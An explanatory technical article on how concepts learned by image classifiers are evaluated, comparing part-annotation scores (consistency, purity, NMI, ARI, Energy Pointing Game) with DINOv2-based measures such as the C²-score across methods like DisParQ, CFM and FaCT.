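# Evaluating learned concepts in image classifiers without human part annotations

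## What a learned concept is and what can be asked of it

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "St Bernard" or "school bus". It computes many layers of numbers between the pixels and the class. What those numbers respond to is determined by training rather than chosen by an engineer. The field of concept-based interpretability tries to break these numbers into elements a person can recognise, called concepts, such as a wheel, fur or grass, and to use them to explain the classifier's output.

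The field has no settled definition of "concept". Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, wrote that a precise definition "is not easy" and instead listed properties a good concept should have. Without an agreed definition, researchers use several tests. They compare concepts with object parts that people have outlined, with the features of a second network, or with the directions that a standard statistical decomposition finds. They also remove concepts from the classifier and observe how its output changes. These tests can give conflicting results for the same concept because they measure different things.

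### From pixels to class scores

VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier, turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of locations, for example, with a vector of 512 numbers at each (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*). The vector is the activation at that location. It depends on a square of pixels that Yeh and colleagues put at 164 on a side, so neighbouring activations draw on heavily overlapping regions of the image.

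The remaining layers combine the 49 activations into one score per class, called a logit, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) write the classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h maps the image x to its activations and g maps the activations to the logits. Concept methods work on the activations that h produces and g receives.

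The simplest candidate for a concept is a single unit, meaning one of the 512 numbers. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) grouped the activations of VGG-16 into clusters and looked at the image patches behind each one. By their rough count, the patches looked alike in about 70% of the clusters, compared with about 30% of the single units. Most later methods also use combinations of units as concepts, either as clusters or as directions in the space of activations.

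### One equation for several methods

Fel and colleagues observed that the common extraction methods all solve versions of one problem. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A, one row per image or per location. Then look for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is a concept vector, and V as a whole is the dictionary. Each row of U lists how strongly every concept is present in one activation. The methods choose U and V to minimize the sum of squared differences between A and UVᵀ.

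In a toy example, the network's activations have three numbers instead of 512, and the dictionary has two concepts, fur = (2, 0, 1) and grass = (0, 1, 1). Three locations in a photograph of a dog on a lawn might give the following results.

| Location | Activation (row of A) | Strengths of fur and grass (row of U) | Rebuilt as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's back | (6, 0, 3) | (3, 0) | 3 × fur |
| Lawn | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 × grass |
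| Paws in the grass | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 1) | fur + grass |

The fit here is exact, but with real activations some error always remains. For example, if the network had computed (2, 1, 2.5) at the paws, fur plus grass would be off by 0.5 in the last number. The equation yields only vectors, and a person names one of them "grass" after looking at the images in which its strength is highest.

The methods differ in the restrictions they place on U and V. K-means assigns each activation exactly one concept, the centre of its cluster, so the paws would have to count as either fur or grass. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most, so it could not return the two vectors above, which are not orthogonal. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers, so concepts can only add to one another, as they do in the table. A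 sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains a small network to compute the strengths and allows only a few concepts from a large dictionary to be active at once.

A dictionary that fits more closely is not necessarily better. On the classifier ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means, yet judged the NMF concepts particularly easy to interpret. Dictionaries also differ in size. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares an NMF method that finds 16 concepts separately for each class with its own SAE, which has 16,384 concepts for all classes together.

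### Attribution maps

A strength in U indicates that a concept is present and, at best, which cell of a coarse grid it is in. An attribution map shows how much each pixel in the image contributed to a number the network computed. If that number is a logit, the map shows which pixels raised the score for a class such as "school bus". If it is the activation of one concept, the map shows where in the image the concept was found.

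For ordinary networks, such maps are approximations. One common method enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of strengths to the size of the photograph, which gives a blurry map. Another uses gradients, which measure how fast the concept's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. To get exact maps, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built their classifier from B-cos transforms, which are layers with no constant terms. For any given image, a stack of these layers is equivalent to multiplying the pixels by a single matrix. Each pixel's contribution is then its value times its weight, and the contributions add up exactly to the concept's activation. At the next stage, the contributions of all the concepts add up to the logit in the same way. In one photograph, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3 per cent of the logit for "school bus".

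The quality of the map affects evaluation as well as display, because any test of where a concept lies takes the map as input. A sound concept with a poor map can therefore get a poor score.

### Concepts found afterwards and concepts built in

Post-hoc extraction starts with a finished classifier that was trained without using concepts, and fits a dictionary of concepts to describe it. ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, is typical. It cuts the images of one class into segments, passes each segment through the network, clusters the resulting activations and then estimates how much each cluster matters for the class.

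Other classifiers are built to compute their answers from concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the first widely known part-prototype network. It learns ten vectors per class, called prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training image. For a new image, the network measures the distance d between each prototype and every location in the grid, and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and computes the logits as weighted sums of these values. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 to a prototype from the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 to one from the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Training requires species labels but no part annotations.

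A concept bottleneck model (CBM) needs people to name the concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to predict 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then to predict one of 200 species from those attributes alone. A user can correct a wrong attribute and see the predicted species change. Training requires concept labels for every image, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes as costly to obtain. Some later versions avoid this labelling by using a language model to propose the concepts and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to score them.

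A model with built-in concepts computes its output through them. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) therefore regard the reasoning of a part-prototype network as correct by design, but they point out that the picture used to show a prototype may still misrepresent it. The design also doesn't guarantee that a prototype stands for one recognisable thing. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues combine extracted and built-in concepts in their classifier by extracting an SAE dictionary from a trained network without labels, then making the network compute its logits from the reconstructed activations UVᵀ.

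### Four separate questions

Ghorbani and colleagues distinguished whether a concept means something to people, whether its examples resemble one another, and whether it is necessary for the classifier's predictions. The tests now in use address four questions, and researchers often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

Alignment is how well a concept's location matches a part that people have annotated, such as a beak. Consistency is whether the concept responds to the same kind of thing from image to image, whatever that thing is. (Nauta and Seifert call this "homogeneity" or "purity", and use "consistency" for whether identical inputs receive identical explanations.) Usefulness is how much the classifier's output depends on the concept. Researchers measure it by changing or deleting the concept's strength in U and running the rest of the network, g, on the result.

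Completeness belongs to a whole set of concepts. Yeh and colleagues compute it by training a small network to turn the concept strengths back into activations, which they feed to the untouched remainder of the classifier. The score is

completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance)

If guessing is 50 per cent accurate, the classifier 90 per cent and the concepts alone 70 per cent, completeness is 0.5. A set of concepts can score low even when every concept in it matters. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Knowing all but one of the inputs allows no better than a guess at the output, so the completeness of that set is zero.

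Consistency requires a measure of similarity between image regions, and the usual choice is DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), a vision transformer trained on 142 million images without labels. It divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. During training, two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and each step moves the student's output closer to the teacher's. A second objective blanks out some of the student's patches and trains it to match the teacher's output for them. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student, so training uses no human judgement about parts. Still, when Oquab and colleagues coloured patches by the main directions of variation in their vectors, the same parts took the same colours across related images, despite changes of pose, style or even object.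 The largest version has 1.1 billion parameters, and the researchers trained smaller ones to reproduce its outputs. The similarity of two regions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Fel and colleagues note that a "grass" concept may be important for describing the activations of a St Bernard image but unimportant for classifying it. The toy network shows this difference for the photograph of the dog. Suppose the logit for "St Bernard" weights the three numbers of each activation by (1, −1, 1) and adds up the results. The dog's back contributes 9, the lawn 0 and the paws 3, for a total of 12. Setting the strength of grass to zero leaves the total at 12, while setting fur to zero reduces it to 0. Grass is needed to rebuild the lawn's activation but has no effect on this logit, which fur alone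 can reproduce.

A concept that responds to grass in every image and to nothing else may have high consistency. Its alignment will still be poor when measured against *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a widely used set of part annotations, because the labels for four-legged animals are head, body, feet and tail, and grass belongs to none of these.

Whether a real classifier depends on the background has to be tested, and ACE has produced examples of both outcomes. Asphalt appears in almost every ImageNet photograph of a police van and forms a coherent cluster, but Ghorbani and colleagues found it unimportant for the class. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. A classifier trained mostly on St Bernards standing on lawns could come to depend on grass in the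 same way, and measuring the concept's alignment or consistency would not reveal this dependence.

### Why evaluate without part labels

The most familiar reason to avoid human part annotations is their cost. Annotators have to trace parts pixel by pixel and agree on where a head stops and a body begins. PartImageNet covers 158 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, and for several years no set of part masks for everyday objects covered more. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since extended such labels to all 1,000 classes. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on about 91,000 newly labelled images, or roughly five minutes per image. Missing classes are therefore much less of a problem for ImageNet, but the masks still cover only 100 images per class, under a tenth of the training set, and a new domain would need its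 own annotations.

Annotators must also decide what the parts are before anyone has looked at the classifier, a difficulty that more money would not remove. Li and colleagues took their part names from the knowledge base Wikidata and from volunteers, and required an object's parts to add up to the whole object, so the background could not be labelled. Nauta and Seifert add that a meaningful prototype may represent a colour, texture or shape rather than a part. Wang and colleagues had the same problem even after commissioning denser annotations for six kinds of vehicle. They had at least four times as many clusters as labelled parts, and some of the extra clusters responded to the sky behind aeroplanes and the tracks beneath trains.

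## Scoring concepts against parts labelled by people

Researchers first used human part labels on a large scale to test single units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images in which annotators had outlined objects, parts, materials and textures. For each unit of a network, they marked the locations with the strongest 0.5% of its activations and compared these with every labelled region using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. A unit with an IoU above 0.04 for "lamp" counted as a lamp detector.

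The same comparison works for clusters, directions and prototypes. Its main advantage is that the labels do not depend on any model. The annotators outlined the beak without reference to the classifier under test, so neither the classifier nor the concept method can affect the outline, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. A concept can also fail the test. A gallery of example images is a much weaker check, because researchers choose which examples to show.

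ProtoPNet's prototypes are supposed to stand for parts such as a bird's head, but for several years the evidence was mostly a few pictures. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, checked all the prototypes against labelled bird parts. Depending on the underlying network, between 68% and 85% of them did not consistently match one part, even among images of a single species.

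### The labelled collections

Most of this work relies on three datasets. One of them, CUB-200-2011 (CUB), has about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators marked up to 15 keypoints on each bird, such as the back, breast and eye. A keypoint is a single point without an outline, so it can show whether a concept is near the eye but not whether it covers the eye and nothing else.

PartImageNet has masks that outline 40 kinds of part. Many classes share a label such as "quadruped head", so researchers can test whether a concept that marks a leopard's head also marks a tiger's. Pascal-Part adds part masks to photographs from PASCAL VOC 2010, an older object-recognition benchmark. Many of its parts are small, so it is the hardest of the three datasets for scores based on overlap.

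### Consistency, stability and purity of prototypes

Huang and colleagues' consistency score applies to part-prototype networks and uses CUB's keypoints. For each prototype, they take every test image of the prototype's species. In each image, they centre a 72 × 72 pixel box on the point where the prototype matches best and list the keypoints inside. For each keypoint, they then calculate the fraction of images in which the box contains it. If the highest fraction is at least 0.8, the prototype is consistent.

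consistency score = consistent prototypes / all prototypes

Suppose a species has ten test images. One prototype's box contains the beak in nine of them, so its highest fraction is 0.9 and it passes. Another prototype's box contains the wing in five images and the belly in the other five, so its highest fraction is 0.5 and it fails. If these were the network's only prototypes, its consistency score would be 50%.

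The stability score measures whether a prototype stays on the same part when the image changes slightly. Huang and colleagues add random noise to the pixels and find the prototype's box again. The score is the fraction of images in which the box contains exactly the same keypoints as before, averaged over all prototypes.

On five networks pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% and its stability from 53.8% to 60.4%. TesNet, a later design, scored 46.8% to 63.1% for consistency, and Huang and colleagues' own network, trained without part labels, scored 56.5% to 72.0%.

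The test is lenient about location because the box covers a tenth of an image at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels. The beak, eye and forehead of a small bird can all fit inside it, so a prototype that lands anywhere on the head may pass. The score also doesn't measure whether a prototype finds the same part on other species.

Huang and colleagues found that the more accurate networks generally had higher consistency and stability. They consider this natural, since a network that compares a head with a stomach will make mistakes. In one exception from their results, combining five copies of ProtoTree, another prototype network, raised accuracy from 82.2% to 87.2% but consistency only from 16.4% to 16.8%.

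Nauta and colleagues used a stricter window when they introduced their prototype network PIP-Net in 2023. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) adapted Nauta and colleagues' purity score to work for any method that produces a map for each concept. For each concept, they take up to ten images with the strongest responses and centre a 32 × 32 pixel window on the peak in each. They then calculate the fraction of images in which the window contains each keypoint, excluding images where that part is hidden. The highest fraction is the concept's purity, and the method's score is the average over concepts.

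This score has no threshold. If the smaller window gave the same counts, the beak prototype would have a purity of 0.9 and the other 0.5, for an average of 0.7. However, ten images are a small sample, and they are the ones on which a concept is likely to score best. A concept that marks beaks when it activates strongly and twigs when it activates weakly could still get a perfect score.

### Scores for a whole dictionary

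With masks, researchers can check every location on an object instead of only the peak. They divide the image into a grid and compare the part that people marked in each cell with the concept that the method assigned to it. The simplest measure is foreground purity, the fraction of cells on the object (the foreground) whose part is the most common one among the cells assigned to the same concept.

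Foreground purity has a well-known weakness, because it does not fall when a method splits one part among many concepts. If every cell had its own concept, purity would be perfect. Two standard measures from the study of clustering penalise such splitting. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is

NMI = 2 I(y; c) / (H(y) + H(c))

where y is the part label of a cell, c is its concept, H is entropy and I is the information that the part and the concept give about each other. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of cells. The Rand index, RI, is the fraction of pairs on which the two labellings agree, either because both put the cells together or because both separate them. ARI corrects this for chance:

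ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

For example, 100 cells might consist of 40 head cells and 60 body cells. Concept A covers the whole head and 10 body cells, and concept B covers the other 50 body cells. Splitting B then gives five concepts of 10 cells each.

| Dictionary | Foreground purity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| A and five pieces of B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
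| The same six, merged by their most common part | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The last row describes the versions of NMI and ARI that Pardyl and colleagues report in their main comparison. They replace each concept with its most common part before calculating the scores, which removes the penalty for splitting a part across several concepts. This may be fair to a method that has separate concepts for the front and side of a head, but it means that none of the three scores shows whether one concept covers a part reliably.

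Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, use a set of scores that does address this. CFM is a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 concepts, trained on local features of CLIP. To turn a concept's activations into a region, they keep the strongest pixels that together hold 90% of its activation. They then calculate three quantities:

- Locality is the IoU between a labelled part and whichever concept fits it best in that image. It is averaged over the images that contain the part, then over parts.
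- Consistency requires the same concept throughout. For each concept and part, it averages the IoU over all images in which either appears, with zero for images that have only one of them. It then takes the best concept for each part and averages over parts.
- Impurity is the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of a concept's activation that falls on each label, including the background. It is 0 for a concept that stays within one label and 0.69 for one that divides its activation equally between two. Lower is better.

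Suppose five concepts each outline the head perfectly, but in a different fifth of the images. Locality for the head is 1, because some concept fits in every image, but consistency is 0.2. Similarly, when Pardyl and colleagues enlarged a dictionary from 1,024 to 8,192 concepts, foreground purity rose from 81.5% to 85.5% and consistency fell from 16.3% to 5.8%.

Locality also depends on how many concepts a method may use per image, because a good fit is more likely with more candidates. Pardyl and colleagues measured a locality of 22.9% for CFM when they kept its 16 strongest concepts in each image, and 38.8% when they kept 64.

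### DisParQ

DisParQ is designed to learn parts without class labels, part labels or text. It builds on DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed, and describes each image with a few concepts.

1. DisParQ combines DINOv2's patch features from several layers and enlarges the grid from 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 locations.
2. A shared dictionary holds 1,024 concept vectors. At each location u, DisParQ compares the feature z_u with every concept vector w_n through the negative squared distance −‖z_u − w_n‖². A softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1, so the concepts compete for each location.
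3. DisParQ averages the shares over the image and keeps the 16 highest-scoring concepts, after a correction that stops a few concepts from dominating the dataset. It then assigns each location to exactly one of the 16.
4. For each chosen concept, it computes how the region in this image differs from the concept vector, and stores the difference as a short code called an attribute. Two dogs' noses can thus share a concept but have different attributes.
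5. A small transformer, the decoder, receives only the concepts, their locations and their attributes. Training adjusts it to reproduce the vector with which DINOv2 summarises the whole image.

The last step tests how much information the description keeps. A linear classifier trained on the decoder's output reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2's summary vector. On CUB, the figures were 89.4% and 90.4%. Part identities and locations alone would not have been enough to reach this accuracy. In a simplified version trained on PartImageNet, removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, so much of the information that separates the classes is in what a part looks like.

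Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ with six other methods that use no class labels, four of which are in the table. PatchSAE is a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 concepts. PIP-Net and ProtoQuant, a newer prototype network, are trained first without class labels and then with them, and the table shows their results from the first stage. All columns except the last are for PartImageNet. Impurity is in raw units, and the other measures are in per cent.

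| Method | Foreground purity | NMI (merged) | ARI (merged) | Locality | Consistency | Impurity | Purity on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 81.5 | 69.8 | 62.3 | 36.4 | 16.3 | 0.385 | 54.5 |
| ProtoQuant | 82.1 | 68.7 | 56.3 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 0.514 | 24.6 |
| PIP-Net | 68.5 | 54.2 | 34.3 | 30.5 | 10.2 | 0.376 | 37.3 |
| PatchSAE | 76.2 | 60.1 | 34.9 | 24.7 | 4.4 | 0.455 | 6.9 |
| CFM | 54.7 | 51.4 | 24.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 | 0.378 | 16.1 |

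The full PartImageNet comparison has ten measures, including classification accuracy and two segmentation scores, and DisParQ led on seven of them. On CUB, it had the highest purity and the smallest error when a simple regression predicted the keypoints from the concepts' positions. Still, a consistency of 16.3% is low in absolute terms. For a typical part, the best single concept overlaps poorly with the mask or is missing from many of the images.

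The scores for DisParQ and CFM are less directly comparable than they appear in the table. CFM learned from general web images and used a different underlying network, while Pardyl and colleagues trained DisParQ on each dataset. When they built DisParQ on CFM's network, its consistency was 13.3%, about one point above CFM's. Most of the difference between DisParQ's 16.3% and CFM's 12.4% therefore comes from DINOv2.

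The ProtoQuant experiments also bear on Huang and colleagues' finding that accuracy and consistency rise together. ProtoQuant's original recipe first adjusts the underlying network with class labels, which raised a linear classifier's accuracy on PartImageNet from 85.2% to 89.1% but lowered foreground purity from 82.1% to 61.2%. Training for classification can evidently make features better at separating classes but worse at separating parts.

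### Finding the same part in other images

Pardyl and colleagues also introduced a retrieval benchmark to test whether a concept keeps its meaning from one kind of object to another. They describe each labelled region, such as the head in one photograph, by a histogram of the concepts inside it. They then rank the labelled regions of all other images by how closely their histograms match that region's. A result is correct if it has the same part label as the original region.

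On PartImageNet, the top result was correct for 79.7% of DisParQ's queries, compared with 79.2% for ProtoQuant and 4.6% for random ranking. Using the labels to find regions from the same broad kind of object, such as quadrupeds, and then ordering them randomly gives 43.9%. DisParQ scores well above this, so its concepts distinguish a head from a tail. On CUB, DisParQ's top result showed the right part for 36.8% of queries, compared with 30.9% for the best other method.

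The benchmark's other main measure, mean average precision, is high only if nearly all regions with the right label rank above the rest. DisParQ scored 30.5% on PartImageNet, ahead of PIP-Net's 27.0% but behind the 44.7% of the reference that uses only the kind of object. On CUB, it scored 9.3%, compared with 7.1% for random ranking. DisParQ thus usually finds one other head, but many heads rank far down the list because they have different concepts. Using the attributes to order regions that share a concept raised the scores to 57.3% on PartImageNet and 28.1% on CUB.

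PDiscoFormer, which uses class labels to help learn a small number of parts, showed the opposite pattern. Its small dictionary has fewer ways to divide up the heads. With 50 parts, its top result on PartImageNet was correct for 71.8% of queries, and its mean average precision was 45.9%.

### Whether people agree with the scores

Pardyl and colleagues recruited 120 people to judge concepts from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM. Each person answered 42 questions about images from CUB, PartImageNet and Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models. In half of the questions, participants saw image patches for one concept and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the patches showed the same thing. In the other half, they saw a concept's patches next to a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region the concept belonged to. The correct answer was the region where the model had located the concept.

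Participants chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM (51.5% in the study's detailed results). Guessing would give at most 25%. Participants also rated DisParQ's concepts as the most consistent overall. But on PartImageNet, where DisParQ had its largest lead in the matching task, the ratings for all three methods were similarly low. People could apparently use a concept to find a region without considering the concept especially consistent.

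These results only partly agree with the label-based scores. CFM has higher mask consistency than PIP-Net (12.4% against 10.2%), but PIP-Net has more than twice CFM's purity on CUB and did better with the participants.

The conflict between the two scores does not seem to come from their different datasets. CFM's dictionary was never fitted to bird photographs, but participants also did better with PIP-Net on PartImageNet, where they correctly matched 53% of its concepts and 49% of CFM's. The training stage does not explain the conflict either. PIP-Net's second stage, which uses class labels, has even lower mask consistency (6.4%) and even higher purity on CUB (47.0%).

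The ranking of methods depends on the score, even when the images and masks are the same. On PartImageNet, ProtoQuant ranks first on foreground purity but last on locality and impurity. PatchSAE ranks third on foreground purity and last on consistency, as expected of a very large dictionary that splits parts into many pure fragments. PIP-Net ranks above CFM on locality, in line with the participants' judgments, but below it on consistency. A claim that one method's concepts match human parts better than another's therefore needs to specify the score.

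The participants' judgments also have limits. On CUB, they matched 65% of DisParQ's concepts and 64% of PIP-Net's, although the two methods differ by 17 points in purity. The study used only 21 of each method's hundreds or thousands of concepts in each task. Wittenmayer and colleagues had five raters judge each of 908 CFM concepts, and more than half of the ratings were "mostly" or "completely" consistent. They did not ask those raters to compare CFM with other methods.

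### The Energy Pointing Game and CBM-Bench

The scores so far need a map of where each concept is active. A supervised concept bottleneck model, which learns its concepts from human labels, may produce only one number per concept for the whole image, such as 0.97 for "has a wing". To test whether the wing is what raised that number, researchers compute an attribution map and compare it with the wing's mask. The Energy Pointing Game does this with a simple ratio:

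score = positive attribution inside the mask / all positive attribution in the image

If 40% of the attribution falls on the wing, the score is 0.4. A map spread evenly over the image would score the fraction of the image that the wing covers. Small parts therefore have a lower baseline, and scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) includes this ratio in a suite of tests for bottleneck models. For supervised models, the suite also measures whether concept scores carry hidden information about the class, how quickly accuracy falls when concepts are removed, and whether each labelled concept has one distinct predictor. The last property is called "purity" in the suite, a different meaning from those above. Other scores in the suite need no part labels and also apply to models that discover their own concepts.

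The researchers tested six supervised models, all built on ResNet-50: the original design by Koh and colleagues and five later variants. On CUB, five of the six predicted at least 95% of concept labels correctly. Energy Pointing scores there were much lower and depended heavily on how the researchers computed the attribution map.

| Attribution method | Original CBM | CEM | MCBM | AR-CBM | SCBM-A | SCBM-G |
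|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.280 | 0.403 | 0.260 | 0.376 | 0.371 | 0.344 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.525 | 0.646 | 0.684 | 0.663 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.219 | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.271 | 0.293 | 0.258 |

Grad-CAM gives a coarse map from the network's last grid, while Input × Gradient works pixel by pixel. Guided Grad-CAM combines the coarse map with a detailed one and keeps attribution mainly where both are high, which would explain its higher scores here. The original model scores 0.28 or 0.65 depending on the attribution method. The ranking of the models also changes, with MCBM last under either version of Grad-CAM but tied for first when Input × Gradient is used.

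On the other two datasets, all three methods gave low scores, from 0.11 to 0.23 on PartImageNet and from 0.05 to 0.10 on Pascal-Part, where smaller parts probably account for some of the drop. Alshami and colleagues conclude that the models locate concepts poorly, and these scores support that for both datasets. The evidence is weaker on CUB, because one of the methods places about two thirds of the attribution inside the mask for most models.

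Another test in the suite, which does not use attribution maps, relies on synthetic bird images in which one attribute has been replaced with one the species does not normally have. The six models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance. Alshami and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorise which attributes go with which species. Such a model can correctly predict "red wing" for an ordinary photograph by recognising the species from the bird's head.

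## Scoring concepts with the features of a pretrained network

A concept scores well against part labels only if it matches an outlined part. One that always marks the upper half of a dog's face will still overlap poorly with the label "head". In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) grade their concepts with Network Dissection, which relies on labels, but warn that gaps in the annotations may bias the evaluation against unsupervised methods.

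A second network can replace the human part labels. Researchers collect the image regions where a concept is active, compute DINOv2 features for each region and measure how similar the features are across regions. The regions only have to resemble one another, so nobody needs to name or outline them. The method therefore works for backgrounds, textures and colours, and for concepts shared between classes, such as a helmet that appears in several sports. It also works at any level of detail, because half a face in one image can match half a face in another.

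Scoring concepts with a pretrained network's features covers far more images than human part annotations do. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues scored concepts on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, which cover all of its classes. This approach mostly requires computing time instead of annotators' work. Alshami and colleagues needed between 8 minutes and 8 hours on a single graphics processor to evaluate a model on 2,405 images with one such score.

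DINOv2 is a natural choice because its features are good at semantic correspondence, the task of finding the point in one image that matches a given point in another, such as the left ear on two different cats. The disadvantage is that every score then depends on which image regions have similar DINOv2 features.

### The C²-score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced the C²-score together with their FaCT classifier. Calculating it for a concept requires the concept's activation on every image and an attribution map for each image. The calculation has five steps.

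1. DINOv2 gives one vector per patch, which is too coarse for a detailed attribution map. A separate network called LoftUp enlarges the grid of vectors to the size of the image, so that every pixel p of image I has a feature vector H_p(I).
2. The average feature vector of the whole dataset is subtracted from each H_p(I), which is called centring.
3. The attribution map is scaled so that its values A_p(I) add up to 1. The concept's region in the image then has the description E(I) = Σ_p A_p(I) H_p(I), an average of the features weighted by the map.
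4. The concept's activations are scaled so that they add up to 1 over all images, which gives each image a weight S(I). The consistency of the concept is the sum, over all pairs of different images, of S(I) S(J) cos(E(I), E(J)).
5. The C²-score is the average consistency of a method's concepts minus the consistency of a random concept.

Centring matters because LoftUp's features share a common component, which makes even unrelated features somewhat similar. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that a point on a broom had some similarity to points in unrelated photographs. Likewise, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first number. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

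The third step makes the score sensitive to the attribution map. If wheel pixels have the feature vector (1, 0) and road pixels (0, 1), a map entirely on the wheel gives the description (1, 0), while a map with a quarter of its weight on the road gives (0.75, 0.25). The cosine between the two is 0.95, so a blurred map lowers the score when the surroundings vary. But if every wheel stands on the same kind of road and every map is blurred in the same way, all the descriptions are identical and the cosine is 1 despite the blur, because the score measures only whether the marked regions are alike.

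Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied the score to the top 5% of the images that activated each concept, with a minimum of ten. If fewer than ten images activated a concept, they used all of them, and they discarded concepts with fewer than five. The score therefore provides little information about what a concept responds to when it activates weakly.

### A worked example

For example, a concept might have only three images, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sum in step 4 includes each pair twice, once in each order.

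| Images | Product of weights | Cosine | Contribution (both orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.42 |

The random concept in step 5 has a random attribution map on every image, cut off at a random threshold. Its consistency over all ImageNet images was 0.0005, so the example concept's score stays at about 0.42.

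Some methods find a separate set of concepts for each class, so each concept appears only in images of that class. Random regions from two photographs of school buses are already fairly similar, and the average baseline within a class was 0.4008. Against this baseline, the example concept scores only about 0.02, hardly better than random regions. The score also depends on the class, because the baselines have a standard deviation of 0.12. The same concept would score 0.14 with a baseline of 0.28 and −0.10 with a baseline of 0.52.

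The published formula also lowers this concept's consistency because it leaves out the pairs that match an image with itself, although the weights add up to 1 only if those pairs are included. Here they account for 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 of the total, so the consistency could not exceed 0.62 even if all three regions were identical. Dividing by 0.62 would correct this, raising the concept's consistency from 0.42 to 0.68 and its score within a class from 0.02 to about 0.28.

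The published definition has no such division. With n equally weighted images, the highest possible consistency is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.998 for 500 images but 0.9 for ten. If the researchers calculated the score exactly as published, concepts with few images are at a disadvantage. This particularly affects class-specific methods, because ImageNet has about 50 test images per class and the selection rule reduces these to ten.

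### Results for FaCT and other methods

In the last block of a ResNet-50 built from B-cos layers, the network's individual channels had an average C²-score of 0.09, while the concepts that FaCT's sparse autoencoder found in the same block scored 0.37. The autoencoder's concepts also scored higher than the channels in the third block of a DenseNet-121 (0.39 against 0.11) and, on the bird photographs of CUB, in the last block of a ResNet-34 (0.58 against 0.32). These comparisons are fairly well controlled, since both sets of concepts come from the same network and have exact attribution maps.

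Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also compared FaCT with two post-hoc methods. CRAFT uses NMF to find 16 concepts for each class, and CRP treats a network's channels as concepts and traces them back to the pixels. FaCT's concepts were more consistent than those of either method, but this doesn't show that its dictionary by itself is better, because the networks and maps also differed. CRAFT and CRP explained an ordinary ResNet-50, and CRAFT's maps were enlarged grids of concept strengths.

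The baselines further complicate the comparison with CRAFT, because subtracting them gives random concepts a score of zero in both settings but leaves the highest possible scores different. A perfect shared concept can score almost 1, while a perfect class-specific one can score about 0.6 on average, or 0.5 if it has ten images and the formula is used as published.

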